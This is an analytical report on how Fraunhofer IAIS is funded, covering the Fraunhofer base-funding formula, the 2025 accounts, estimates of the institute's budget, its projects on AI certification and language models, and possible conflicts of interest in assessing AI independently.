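# How Fraunhofer IAIS is funded, and what that means for its work on trustworthy AI and certification

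## How the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft pays for its research

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft is a German non-profit association, founded in 1949, that conducts applied research for use in industry and public life. In 2025 it had 75 institutes and about 30,900 employees. Each institute specialises in a field such as lasers, ceramics or IT security. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) works on artificial intelligence in Sankt Augustin near Bonn and has around 350 employees. Its researchers develop language models and methods for testing whether an AI application is trustworthy. Such tests can support later certification, in which an independent body formally states that a product, process or system meets set requirements. Like the other institutes, IAIS is a profit centre within the association and not a separate legal entity, so the association's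 funding rules apply to it directly.

Three kinds of income pay for the institutes' work. Base funding comes from the federal government and the states in a ratio of 90 to 10 and is not tied to a particular project. Public project funding consists of competitive grants from federal ministries, the states or the EU, each for a project with a defined plan. Industrial revenue comes from companies, which pay for research they commission or for licences to Fraunhofer's patents. Fraunhofer calls all work funded from these three sources "contract research", including work that no client commissioned.

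Under the Fraunhofer model, base funding may cover at most a third of contract research. The institutes have to earn the rest, ideally in equal parts from industry and from public projects. Fraunhofer applies this pressure deliberately. According to the *Finances* page on its website, the need to win contracts "fosters entrepreneurial thinking and activities".

Fraunhofer needs base funding even though it sells research, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Science and Industry*, a 2012 paper by two of its managers, Klingner and Behlau. A new technology takes at least three to five years of investment before an institute can offer it to clients. A manufacturer recovers such costs through the price of its products, but Fraunhofer, as a non-profit association, may not sell products in volume and normally bills research contracts at cost. Project grants are no substitute for base funding,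 because an institute must spend them on the plan it submitted, even if its findings suggest a different direction. Klingner and Behlau wrote that certification, testing and consulting might bring in "quick money" but would distance Fraunhofer from the scientific community and push it into markets where private companies dominate.

### Where the model came from

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft was poor and had little standing for its first two decades, according to Hohn's *Forschungspolitik als Ordnungspolitik* (1989). In the mid-1950s, it lost its place in federal research funding after disputes with rival organisations over responsibilities. It turned to commissioned research for industry, supported mainly by the state of Baden-Württemberg, but had little to offer companies without research of its own, which it could not fund without their contracts. Money from the defence ministry solved this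 problem. In 1969, the ministry provided almost 40 million marks of Fraunhofer's 60.4 million budget, while commissioned research accounted for only 11 million. People in research policy called the association a *Lumpensammler*, a rag-and-bone man, because it seemed to pick up institutes and contracts wherever it found them.

The federal government began giving the association regular institutional funding in 1968. The reform that created the present model followed in 1973 and 1974, and the federal cabinet approved it in 1973. The reform was based on the view that applied researchers, left to themselves, would drift towards problems of their own choosing, whereas a paying client sets the goal and watches the spending. The government therefore decided to reward the association for winning contracts, and from 1975 the research ministry gave it one mark of base funding for every mark of contract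 income. The association's income from commissioned research for industry and the state rose from 64.2 million marks in the mid-1970s to 251 million a decade later.

Hohn warns against crediting the reform with all of this. He says the defence money had already carried the association over the threshold, contract research was growing slowly but steadily, and the ministry built on structures that had formed without a plan. But he accepts that the matching rule started a new phase of growth.

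The matching rule no longer determines how much base funding the association as a whole receives. By 2012, Klingner and Behlau were describing this funding as a lump sum that the executive board negotiates with the ministries. Contracts still affect how headquarters divides that sum among the institutes.

### The accounts for 2025

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft spent €3,574 million in 2025, according to its annual report for that year, *Innovations for People and Markets*. Of this, €3,152 million went to contract research, €203 million to buildings and large equipment, and €219 million to work with separate long-term funding, most of it defence research. The table shows where the money for contract research came from.

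| Source of income, contract research 2025 | € million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Company contracts | 768 | 24.4% |
| Licence fees from industry | 198 | 6.3% |
| **Industrial revenue** | **966** | **30.6%** |
| Federal research ministry | 413 | 13.1% |
| Federal economics ministry | 226 | 7.2% |
| Other federal ministries | 116 | 3.7% |
| German states | 186 | 5.9% |
| European Union | 157 | 5.0% |
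| Other (foundations, universities, research funders) | 156 | 4.9% |
| **Public project funding** | **1,254** | **39.8%** |
| **Base funding (by subtraction)** | **932** | **29.6%** |
| **Total** | **3,152** | **100%** |

Both ministries changed their names in 2025, so they appear in older project records under their previous abbreviations. The research ministry went from BMBF to BMFTR, and the economics ministry from BMWK to BMWE.

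The base funding figure was calculated by subtracting other income from the total, and it is probably somewhat too high. In 2025 Fraunhofer drew €60 million from a reserve of past licence income to balance the budget and meet extra needs at the institutes, and since that year the published total has included spending from reserves. The 2024 figures also suggest that subtraction gives too high a result. It puts base funding for contract research and building together at €1,134 million, while the business plan provided for only €1,015 million, according to Fraunhofer's *Monitoringbericht 2025 Pakt für Forschung und Innovation* (2025), a yearly report on its activities under its long-term funding agreement with the federal and state governments. Money carried over from earlier years may explain part of the difference.

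Fraunhofer's headline figure is the share of contract research that its institutes finance from outside income, which it put at 71.1 percent for 2025. Dividing the €2,220 million of project revenue by the €3,152 million total in the table gives 70.4 percent, because Fraunhofer uses a different denominator. It adds depreciation on equipment to staff and running costs, while the table's total includes actual spending on new equipment that year. It also leaves out research groups that are still being set up and one-off balance sheet effects. On Fraunhofer's basis, industry supplied 31.0 percent, federal and state projects 30.1 percent, the EU 5.0 percent and other sources 5.0 percent.

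More than half of the 71 percent classed as external income consists of grants. Base funding and federal, state and EU projects together come to €2,030 million, or 64 percent of contract research. The share rises to 69 percent if all the "other" income also counts as public. Allowing for the doubt about base funding, governments paid for roughly two-thirds of the research and companies for a little under a third. About a fifth of what companies paid was licence fees. Fraunhofer's most successful source of these fees is pools of patents on audio and video encoding. Research that companies ordered and paid for made up just under a quarter of the total.

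Some of that quarter may be public money that reached Fraunhofer through companies. A company with a government grant for a development project can commission part of the work from an institute, which then books a company contract even though the state has covered some of the company's costs. The accounts do not show whether this happened, because Fraunhofer sorts industrial revenue by the payer's line of business and country, not by where the payer got the money. Manufacturers supplied 48.0 percent of this revenue. Firms in professional, scientific and technical services, a group that includes research companies and managers of patent pools, supplied 27.8 percent, and information and communication companies 4.6 percent. Another 2.6 percent, or about €25 million, came directly from public customers in public administration and defence. The 31 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit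 on what private companies contribute from their own funds.

Fraunhofer's revenue from industry grew by 11 percent in 2025, to a record, while its project funding from the federal government fell by 11 percent. Grants from the economics ministry fell by 15 percent and those from the research ministry by 8 percent. The states and the EU made up part of the loss. Industry's share remains below the goal Fraunhofer set under its funding agreement, an average of 33 percent by 2025. Fraunhofer reported 29 percent for 2024 but described the measure as on schedule.

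### How an institute earns its base funding

Headquarters distributes most base funding according to institutes' performance, and Fraunhofer names direct commissions from companies as the most important factor. The most detailed published description of this system is Klingner and Behlau's from 2012. At that time, a formula allocated 65 percent of the base funding. Another 15 percent went to internal programmes for which institutes competed, 10 percent to equipment, and 10 percent to purposes chosen by the executive board, including the rescue of institutes in financial trouble.

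The formula had four terms. An institute's yearly entitlement G was

G = €0.6 million + 12% of its budget + r × its industrial revenue + 15% of its EU revenue,

where the rate r was either 10 or 40 percent. The higher rate appears to have applied to industrial revenue in the band between 25 and 55 percent of the institute's budget, and the lower rate to revenue below and above that band.

For example, if an institute with a budget of €20 million earns €7 million (35 percent) from industry and signs another company contract worth €100,000, it gains a claim to €40,000 of base funding. The client's money pays for the work the client ordered, while the institute can spend the base funding on research of its own choosing. If the contract enlarges the budget rather than replacing other income, the 12 percent term can add up to €12,000. For an institute with only 20 percent of its budget from industry,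 the same contract would bring €10,000 through the industry term. A European grant of €100,000 would bring €15,000, and a German ministry grant of the same size would bring nothing beyond the budget term.

These rates are from 2012 and may have changed since. They gave an institute already inside the favoured band good reason to write its next proposal for a company rather than a ministry. Above 55 percent the reward dropped again, which limited the gain from becoming a pure service provider. The association received a negotiated sum, about €424 million in 2011, so a larger entitlement for one institute left less for the others.

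The formula as described counted a routine test or consulting job for a company the same as a research project of equal value. Klingner and Behlau called industrial revenue a dominant indicator of success but added that Fraunhofer needed other evidence to prove that it earned the money with high-level research and not with low-level consulting. Research and consulting are hard to separate at an institute that develops AI tests, because its research produces testing procedures that companies might pay to have applied.

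Fraunhofer also generally expects the winners of its internal grants to follow them up with projects that clients commission. In 2024 these grants took up more than 17 percent of base funding, or €150 million. The largest programme, PREPARE, spent €34.8 million on early research that several institutes carry out together. Another scheme supports regional centres for bringing research into use. Each centre gets €1 million a year from Fraunhofer, and its members must raise at least €1 million in public projects and €2 million from industry.

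There is some evidence that this spending brings in contracts. Fraunhofer studied the industrial revenue, from 2000 to 2021, of research groups that received money from PREPARE and its two predecessors. For each group, the evaluators used machine learning to build a "synthetic control", a prediction of the group's revenue without the grant. They compared this prediction with the group's actual revenue and ran placebo tests to check whether the method also found effects where there could be none. For some groups they found no effect or a negative one, but across the whole portfolio, one euro of grant money led to four euros of commissioned research for companies within five years.

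That is a large return, but Fraunhofer was evaluating its own programmes. The groups had also won their grants in a competition, and reviewers may have picked those that already had clients in sight, which a prediction based on past revenue may not account for. The revenue is also Fraunhofer's own, and it would take data on the client companies to tell whether they grow faster or become more productive after they hire an institute.

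### Pressure on institutes since 2025

An institute that runs a deficit must repay it from the following year's base funding. Under the rules that Klingner and Behlau described, an institute that could not balance its budget had to cut capacity, and headquarters could also send in experts from elsewhere in the association to take over some of the management. Institutes cannot borrow to cover a deficit because the association, as a recipient of public funds, may not use bank credit or the capital markets.

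In 2025 the executive board added a more forward-looking index called TRAX, from the German for "viability in the Fraunhofer model". Fraunhofer uses it to assess each institute over three horizons. The assessment for the present rests mainly on the institute's immediate finances. The medium-term assessment includes the balance between sources of revenue, and the long-term assessment includes the institute's scientific profile and capacity for innovation. A headquarters unit called the "strategy hub" processes the results, and the board uses them to make recommendations for the institute.

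If an institute is already in difficulty, a multi-stage crisis process begins. The board can then use what Fraunhofer calls "extraordinary governance instruments" to bring the institute back into line with the model. The annual report does not explain these instruments or give the index value at which the board would use them. The board also planned to begin what it describes as a transformation process in 2026 to protect the balance of the model. Fraunhofer is also cutting back, and its workforce shrank by 979 people, or 3.1 percent, during 2025.

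The board's standard, as Fraunhofer states it, is that each institute's income must be evenly balanced between industrial and public-sector revenue. The association as a whole falls short, because industry supplied only 44 percent of its project revenue in 2025. An institute that relies mainly on ministry grants may therefore have sound finances today and still appear in the index as a medium-term risk. To improve its position, it would need to win more work from companies.

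## What is known about the budget of Fraunhofer IAIS

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Fraunhofer IAIS meets the board's standard of balanced income. The institute's current profile gives its size but not its budget, and its finances are part of the association's accounts. But its early annual reports break down its income by source, which is a starting point for estimating its budget today.

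### Legal position and management

IAIS is not a separate legal entity, so the association is the legal party when a company orders a study from the institute or a ministry awards it a grant. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Imprint*, the legal notice on one of its websites, gives the association's Munich registration and tax number. The institute's income and spending go into the association's accounts. IAIS has no statutory accounts of its own, but it does have an internal budget to balance.

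Stefan Wrobel and Dirk Hecker manage the institute, which has six departments and several central divisions, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *About us*. Wrobel has been a director since the institute began in 2006, at first alongside Thomas Christaller. Hecker was working there by 2008 on methods for measuring how many people see an advertising poster.

A board of trustees advises the management and connects the institute with industry, science and the public sector. Fraunhofer IAIS lists ten trustees for the board's October 2025 meeting. Seven work for companies, including the chair, Ralf Klinkenberg, who is from the software company Altair. Others in this group are from the hospital group Sana, the chemicals maker Covestro and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD. The remaining three trustees come from the Federation of German Industries, the University of Cologne and the public broadcaster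 WDR.

No ministry official is on that list, but the early boards had several members from government. Fraunhofer IAIS's first annual report, *Jahresbericht 2005/2006* (2007), lists 21 members of the first board, including a serving and a retired official of the federal research ministry. Deutsche Telekom, the training equipment maker Festo Didactic and the newspaper publisher Neue Zürcher Zeitung each had a trustee on the board and were also on the institute's list of clients and partners. By 2008 the board had shrunk to 14 members, one of them an official of the federal economics ministry, which was then funding research on text analysis at the institute.

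The trustees' published role is to advise. The institute wrote in its early reports that they regularly reviewed its client projects and research, and advised its management and the association's executive board on its programme of work. At Fraunhofer ITWM, the association's institute for industrial mathematics, the executive board appoints the trustees in agreement with the institute's management, according to its web page *Board of Trustees*. IAIS presumably follows the same procedure.

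### From state research centre to Fraunhofer institute

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft created IAIS on 1 July 2006 by merging its institutes for Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS) and Media Communication (IMK). Both very probably came from GMD, a state research centre for information technology based at Schloss Birlinghoven in Sankt Augustin, which is still the address of IAIS. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft absorbed GMD in 2001 and put eight of GMD's former institutes into a new group for information and communication technology. The federal research minister, Edelgard Bulmahn, had agreed the merger with GMD with the heads of both organisations, according to ERCIM, a European network of computer science institutes.

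The former GMD institutes now had to earn most of their money under the Fraunhofer model. Companies appear to have paid for about 1 percent of AIS's operating budget in 2002. Their share rose to 29 percent by 2005 and 33 percent in 2006. At IMK, the share from companies never rose above 14 percent from 2002 to 2006. It fell to 7 percent in 2006, when IMK's income from companies halved to €0.5 million. IMK made up for the loss with EU grants, which grew by €0.7 million.

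Both institutes also depended on extra base funding to balance their budgets. In 2005 they needed €4.3 million of it, more than a quarter of their combined operating budgets. In 2006 they needed €1.1 million, nearly all of it for IMK. AIS needed only €140,000 and described the year as the most successful in its history.

The directors wrote that the two institutes were merging because they had been working together more and more closely and approached the same subject from complementary perspectives. The merger also meant that, from January 2007, an institute that earned a third of its budget from companies shared a single budget with one that earned 7 percent from them. It is unclear whether this financial effect was part of the motive.

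The table adds the two institutes' accounts together for 2005 and 2006 and compares them with the figures for the merged institute in its *Jahresbericht 2008*.

| Source of income, € million (share of budget) | 2005 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3.6 (22%) | 3.7 (23%) | 6.5 (35%) |
| European Union | 1.2 (8%) | 2.9 (18%) | 3.8 (20%) |
| Federal government, states and other | 3.7 (23%) | 4.2 (26%) | 3.4 (18%) |
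| Base funding and unexplained remainder | 7.6 (47%) | 5.6 (34%) | 4.9 (26%) |
| **Total** | **16.1** | **16.3** | **18.6** |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. For 2008 the institute published its total budget, its total earnings and its income from companies and the EU, so the other two figures in that column were calculated by subtraction. The totals are also not quite comparable between years, because the earlier ones are operating budgets and the 2008 total may include almost €1 million of investment.

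Even so, the share of the budget that the institute did not earn itself fell from nearly half to about a quarter within three years. Income from companies grew by more than three-quarters between 2006 and 2008. Much of the work that the institute presented that year was data analysis for marketing, such as a tool Deutsche Post had commissioned for planning direct mail campaigns. With 35 percent of its budget from companies, IAIS would have been within the band that Fraunhofer's formula favoured in 2012.

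These figures long predate the institute's current work on AI assessment and large language models. IAIS published at least one more annual report, for 2010 and 2011. Newer figures may exist in later reports, parliamentary answers or state budget papers.

### Estimates of today's budget

The figure of around 350 employees comes from Fraunhofer IAIS's July 2026 profile, *Intelligent Systems that Work!* The institute now also has sites in Dresden and Heilbronn.

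*Fraunhofer IAIS*, an old profile on the job site Academic Positions, lists a budget of about €20 million and nearly 280 employees. The profile is undated but probably from around 2009, because it lists exactly the six research fields that IAIS had adopted by 2008, including "cooperating objects" and adaptive robotics, and the institute's workforce grew from 267 to 284 during that year.

The old profile implies a budget of about €71,000 per employee. At that rate, today's budget for 350 employees would be €25 million. This is probably too low, because wages have risen a good deal since 2009.

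The association's current average gives a higher estimate. In 2025 the association spent roughly €102,000 per employee on contract research, so an institute of 350 people with average costs would need about €36 million.

However, IAIS used to spend less per employee than the Fraunhofer average. Its 2008 budget was about €65,500 per employee. According to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Jahresbericht 2009*, the association as a whole spent €1.3 billion on contract research with 17,000 employees, or about €76,000 each. If IAIS still spends about 14 percent less per employee than the average, its budget today would be around €31 million.

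All three figures are estimates, not published data, and the way the institute counts its staff could make them wrong. Its old total of 280 included students. In 2006, AIS and IMK had 251 people between them, including 54 student assistants and 22 trainees, and only 166 were core staff. Their combined operating budget was about €65,000 per person, or €98,000 per core staff member. It is unclear whether the 350 employees of 2026 include students. If they are all core staff, the budget would be €34 million even at 2006 costs, and wage growth since then would take it well above €36 million.

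The association's average is also a poor guide to the cost of any one institute, because some need expensive laboratories. Fraunhofer ISIT, a microelectronics institute, had 180 employees and a budget of €34.7 million in 2024, according to its *Finances, personnel, organization*. That is about €193,000 per employee, almost twice the average. An institute that mainly writes software and analyses data should need less equipment, which fits the low figure for IAIS in 2008. But training language models takes a lot of computing power, and if IAIS pays for this itself, its costs may have moved closer to the average.

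A budget of around €30 million is therefore plausible, but it could be several million euros lower or considerably higher.

### Why the association's averages do not fit one institute

Even a reliable total would not show who pays. The association's shares for 2025 may not apply to IAIS, because institutes that publish their own figures differ widely from the association's average and from each other. If the shares did apply, a budget of €31 million would include about €9.5 million from companies.

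| Institute | Field | Year | Industry | Public projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIS | Integrated circuits, audio coding | 2023 | 53% | 30% |
| IIS | | 2024 | 42% | 23% |
| IIS | | 2025 | 58% | 24% |
| ISIT | Microelectronics | 2024 | 34% | 22% |
| IAP | Polymers | 2024 | 24% | 41% |
| **All institutes** | | **2025** | **31%** | **40%** |

Fraunhofer IIS, whose researchers helped develop the mp3 audio format, is the most dependent on industry of the three, though the share can change quickly. Companies paid for 53 percent of its expenses in 2023, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *€250.5 million in funding*, then 42 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2025, according to its *Facts and figures* for those years. Licence fees may explain some of these changes. Patents on audio and video coding are Fraunhofer's best source of such fees, and the largest group of the institute's new inventions in 2025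 concerned audio, video, mobile communications and related fields.

The polymer institute IAP depends much more on grants. It received €12.7 million from public projects in 2024 and €7.5 million from industry, according to Fraunhofer IAP's *The Institute in figures*. Another €9.8 million came from Fraunhofer itself, about half of it from internal funding programmes. The optics institute IOF also earned more from the public sector than from industry, with €20.2 million and €16.3 million respectively in 2025, according to Fraunhofer IOF's *Jahresbericht / Annual Report 2025*.

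The percentages are only roughly comparable. IIS leaves investments out of its expenses and bases its figures on projections made in January of the following year. The shares for ISIT and IAP are based on their whole budgets, and IAP's budget includes unusually high investments of almost €3.2 million. ISIT also lists €5.6 million from "others", some of which may be public. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between 24 and 58 percent.

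If IAIS had a budget of €31 million and the same share of industrial revenue as IAP, companies would pay it about €7.5 million a year. With the share that IIS had in 2025, they would pay €18 million. The institute's own share in 2008, 35 percent, is no more reliable as a guide, because its two predecessors had a share of 23 percent two years earlier.

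## What the grants and contracts paid for

More is known about Fraunhofer IAIS's projects than about its budget. Since 2018 it has done its main work on AI assessment and language models with public grants, which it shared with universities, companies and other institutes. The table lists the most important projects. Each sum is for the whole project, not for IAIS alone. A dash marks a sum or date missing from the funders' and partners' project descriptions.

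| Project | Funder | Sum | Period | Purpose or output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KI.NRW | State of North Rhine-Westphalia | – | since late 2018 | Advice and contacts for companies |
| ZERTIFIZIERTE KI | State of North Rhine-Westphalia | – | March 2021 to December 2026 | Criteria and tools for testing AI |
| OpenGPT-X | Federal economics ministry | €14–15 million | January 2022 to March 2025 | Language model Teuken-7B |
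| Lamarr Institute | Federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia | about €126 million up to 2028 | since July 2022 | Research on machine learning |
| MISSION KI | Federal government | €32 million | partners announced November 2023 | Standards for a voluntary AI quality label |
| DeployAI | European Union | €28 million | – | Platform for AI services |

OpenGPT-X is the only one of the six for which a Fraunhofer share is known. Fraunhofer was to receive €6.3 million over three years for IAIS and Fraunhofer IIS together, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Startschuss für OpenGPT-X* (2022). Even if IAIS had received all of it, that would have been about €2 million a year, or some 7 percent of a €30 million budget.

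### Certification

The institute's work on certification is part of a state programme that it helped start. In late 2018 the cabinet of North Rhine-Westphalia set up KI.NRW, a platform for bringing AI research into the state's companies, and IAIS took charge of it. By May 2019 the platform's aims included a seal of quality for trustworthy AI. That month IAIS and the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, announced that they would develop an assessment catalogue that testing organisations could use to judge AI applications, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019). They planned to publish it in early 2020, but it did not appear until 2021.

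In 2019, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers from IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne laid the groundwork in a white paper, *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Cremers, Englander and colleagues). It divides trustworthiness into six fields: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, safety, and reliability. Safety covers the usual questions of safe operation, while reliability covers the difficulty of testing complex models such as deep neural networks. The white paper builds on recommendations that a European Commission expert group issued in April 2019. The team considered these too general for certification, so they added legal requirements and made the criteria more specific.

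The white paper derives the requirements in each of its six fields from existing ethical and legal principles, such as equal treatment. It separates the fields so that, as far as possible, a different specialist can examine each one. The fields became the basis of the catalogue, but an examiner still needs a way to measure whether a system meets a requirement. For AI in manufacturing, IAIS developed a testing tool that starts from an exact description of where the system will operate. The testers then describe the possible inputs through a set of meaningful parameters and search systematically for errors, according to a release on the science news service idw. For a camera that inspects metal parts, the parameters might be the lighting, the viewing angle and the type of scratch. If the camera misses scratches only in dim light, the testers can record that condition and the error rate, and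 another examiner can repeat the test.

In November 2020 IAIS and the BSI signed an agreement to develop test procedures that could serve as a basis for technical standards. Their first large project was ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), which the state's economics ministry funds and IAIS coordinates. The project began in March 2021 and was due to end in February 2026, but the partners now have until December 2026, according to DIN's *Certified AI*. DIN, the German standards body, is a partner, as are the universities of Bonn and Cologne and RWTH Aachen. The BSI and about 25 organisations from industries such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and retail are associated partners.

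Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020) sets out a plan in which companies would define their needs, help set the test criteria and carry out pilot tests. The state's economics ministry, which funded the project, included marketability among the project's goals in a report to the state parliament, *Landesförderung KI-Phase II* (MWIKE NRW, 2025). DIN lists the transfer of results into "concrete economic offers" as a focus of the project. The grant therefore paid for developing a service as well as for research.

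The cost of the certification project is unclear. In October 2019 the ministry told the state parliament that it planned to provide about €18 million for AI projects in 2020. According to MWIDE NRW's *Sitzung des Ausschusses für Digitalisierung und Innovation am 7. November 2019* (2019), this sum covered KI.NRW, the new certification project and several others, including a blockchain institute, so the certification project can have received only part of it.

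The federal government later paid for similar work through MISSION KI, an initiative of acatech (the German academy of engineering sciences) and the federal digital ministry. In November 2023 the initiative chose six organisations, including IAIS, the accounting firm PwC and the TÜV AI Lab, to develop quality and testing standards for a voluntary AI label, according to acatech's *Mission KI* (2023). Its €32 million also had to pay for new AI centres, links between data spaces and support for start-ups, so it is hard to tell from the total how much IAIS received.

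### Language models

Before OpenGPT-X, IAIS and Fraunhofer IIS were building a voice-assistant platform for companies, designed to comply with data protection rules, in a project called SPEAKER. In January 2022 the two institutes took the lead in OpenGPT-X, a consortium of ten partners that wanted to develop a large language model for Europe. The project had a budget of €19 million, of which the federal economics ministry was to provide €14.9 million. The partners included Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre with a supercomputer, the AI company Aleph Alpha, and the broadcaster WDR, which in 2025 also had a representative on IAIS's board of trustees.

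The partners had planned a model for the five most widely spoken languages in Europe. Teuken-7B, which they released in November 2024, covers all 24 official languages of the EU, and about half of its initial training data is in languages other than English, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and open source* (2024). The team also developed a new tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to process. It lowers training costs compared with other multilingual tokenizers, particularly for languages with long words, such as German and Finnish. Companies may use one version of the model commercially for free.

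Teuken-7B is smaller than originally planned. The partners had promised a model about as large as the leading American and Asian ones, but Teuken-7B has seven billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020.

Both the institute and the ministry justified the project with "digital sovereignty", the idea that Europe should not depend on foreign technology. At the launch, Nicolas Flores-Herr, who led the project at IAIS, said a European language model was essential for digital sovereignty and economic independence. In 2024 Franziska Brantner, a state secretary at the economics ministry, said the ministry was funding the project because such innovations strengthened sovereignty, competitiveness and resilience.

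The title of the funding programme refers to "applications and data spaces" in Gaia-X, a European initiative to connect cloud services and data under common rules. The title does not mention sovereignty or language models. To fit the programme, the consortium promised language applications for transport, finance and the media that companies could use through Gaia-X.

IAIS kept working on language models after the grant for OpenGPT-X ended in March 2025. It takes part in the EU projects TrustLLM and OpenEuroLLM, and presents Soofi, a new family of open models for companies and public authorities, as part of its research network, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Our research network*. A department head at IAIS also coordinates DeployAI, which develops a European platform for AI services, according to a release on idw. IAIS is one of the institutions behind the JUPITER AI Factory in Jülich, which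 is meant to give companies and researchers access to one of Europe's fastest supercomputers. The institute again describes its EU projects as a way to strengthen digital sovereignty.

In June 2025 MWIKE NRW reported on preparations for LEAM, a project to develop European language models for industry. The money would come from STARK, a federal programme that supports coal regions through structural change.

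### Longer-term funding

The Lamarr Institute is probably a steadier source of income for IAIS than any of these projects. It now has permanent funding from the federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, according to a 2026 release on idw. The institute began in July 2022 as the successor to the research centre ML2R. Its members are IAIS, the logistics institute Fraunhofer IML, TU Dortmund and the University of Bonn. The state and the federal government promised it about €126 million up to 2028, according to *KI made in Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2022), a press release from the state's science ministry.

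The Lamarr Institute's funding comes to roughly €20 million a year. If its four members shared this equally, IAIS would receive about €5 million, or a sixth of a €30 million budget. The actual split may be quite different, but Lamarr could well contribute more to IAIS's budget than OpenGPT-X did. Stefan Wrobel, a director of both institutes, said in 2022 that Lamarr researchers would introduce trustworthy AI in companies and certify it.

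The state still funds KI.NRW, which offers small and medium-sized companies free consultations and helps them plan their first AI applications. IAIS is also a leading partner in WestAI, a service centre that gives companies and researchers access to AI services and computing infrastructure. In WestAI, IAIS works on multimodal AI, which combines kinds of data such as text and images.

The institute's work in Heilbronn has private support. IAIS and Fraunhofer IAO develop self-learning software agents there at a research centre for hybrid AI, one of nine Fraunhofer centres in the city that the Dieter Schwarz Foundation helped to establish. Dieter Schwarz built up the supermarket chain Lidl. Fraunhofer counts foundation grants as public project funding, so the Heilbronn money may appear as public in the accounts although it comes from a private donor.

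### Work for companies

Contracts with companies are harder to trace than grants, because neither side has to publish them. IAIS offers companies AI assessments, help with AI strategy, and courses in data science and AI. Some courses lead to a certificate, which confirms what a person has learned, not that an AI system is trustworthy. IAIS describes these services in its current profile without naming clients or prices.

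Public projects can bring the institute into contact with future clients. IAIS manages KI.NRW, a platform that offers companies free consultations. After the release of Teuken-7B, the institute also offered companies free sessions in which its scientists explained what they could do with the model. Fraunhofer IAIS's web page *OpenGPT-X* describes how to adapt the model to a company's own needs. If such contacts lead to paid work, they also help the institute earn base funding. Converge Digest's *Germany Drives AI Sovereignty with OpenGPT-X and Teuken-7B LLM* reports that Deutsche Telekom adopted the model, but it is unclear whether IAIS earned anything from this.

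### Did the money set the agenda?

If grants determined what IAIS works on, its topics should appear after the funding starts and disappear when it ends. Certification seems at first to fit the first part of this pattern. The state set up KI.NRW a few months before IAIS announced the catalogue. In his foreword to the white paper, the state's economics minister, Andreas Pinkwart, credited his government with creating the certification.

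But the institute had also helped to create the programme. In 2019 Fraunhofer IAIS called its deputy director, Dirk Hecker, a co-initiator of KI.NRW. Wrobel later sat on the platform's scientific committee, according to the state economics ministry's magazine, *MWIDE ZOOM* (2022). The institute says it often initiates and leads its long-term partnerships. It also helps to write international standards for trustworthy AI through ISO. IAIS could therefore influence both what the state funded and the standards that future tests might follow.

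Some of its researchers were interested in the subject long before the grants. Armin Cremers, who co-wrote the white paper, co-edited reports on AI and responsibility for the Association of German Engineers in the early 1990s. When Wrobel announced the agreement with the BSI in 2020, he said that IAIS had steadily expanded its research on making AI safe over the previous years, though he had good reason to stress the institute's experience in that announcement.

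IAIS and the BSI announced the catalogue almost two years before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, so the Act cannot explain how the work began. The institute may have expected some regulation, since the Commission's expert group was already at work. The Act better explains the later federal interest. MISSION KI chose its partners in November 2023, when negotiations on the law were almost over. At the time, the digital minister, Volker Wissing, called for European rules that left room for innovation.

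The money made more of a difference to the institute's work on language models. IAIS had been analysing text since at least 2008, and OpenGPT-X began ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the institute was not following the boom that ChatGPT set off. But IAIS said in 2022 that only large companies or consortia could develop such powerful models, because of the computing power required. The institute probably could not have trained Teuken-7B without a large grant and the supercomputer in Jülich.

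After the grant ended, work on language models continued, but largely in other publicly funded projects. This shows that the institute could find new funders for the topic, but not that it would have pursued the topic without them.

On this evidence, funders influenced the scale and form of the work more than the choice of subject. IAIS was already interested in trustworthy AI before the state paid for a version of the research meant to produce marketable tests. The institute was also already familiar with language technology when the federal economics ministry made a much larger project possible and tied it to Gaia-X.

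IAIS has developed its assessment methods within KI.NRW since 2019, and the grant for ZERTIFIZIERTE KI runs out at the end of December 2026. If the institute finds no new public funder, it will have to pay for further certification work from base funding or from what companies will spend on assessments.

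## Whether an institute funded this way can assess AI independently

If companies replace the state as the main funders of certification work, IAIS will depend more on the firms whose systems it assesses. IAIS also offers services other than testing, and the threat to its independence also depends on which of these it provides to the same firms.

### The roles IAIS holds today

In February 2025 IAIS announced a new department, AI Assurance and Assessments. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), the department develops test criteria and software, advises companies on the EU AI Act and tests their AI systems. Its head, Maximilian Poretschkin, said IAIS had already used the criteria in its assessment catalogue to examine many applications from various companies.

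The table shows how each of the institute's roles could affect its judgement when it assesses a client's system.

| Role | Held today? | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Author of test methods | Yes | IAIS may prefer its own methods to better ones |
| Contributor to ISO standards | Yes | New standards may increase demand for its services |
| Paid tester | Yes | The client chooses and pays IAIS |
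| Consultant | Yes | IAIS may have to judge its own advice |
| Trainer | Yes | IAIS may assess the work of people it trained |
| Builder of models and applications | Yes | IAIS may assess its own work or a competitor's |
| Certifier of AI systems | Apparently not | Refusing a certificate may cost IAIS other contracts |

Testing a system differs from certifying it, because a tester only reports how the system performed. Where EU law requires an outside assessment, only a notified body may carry it out. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task, often on the basis of accreditation.

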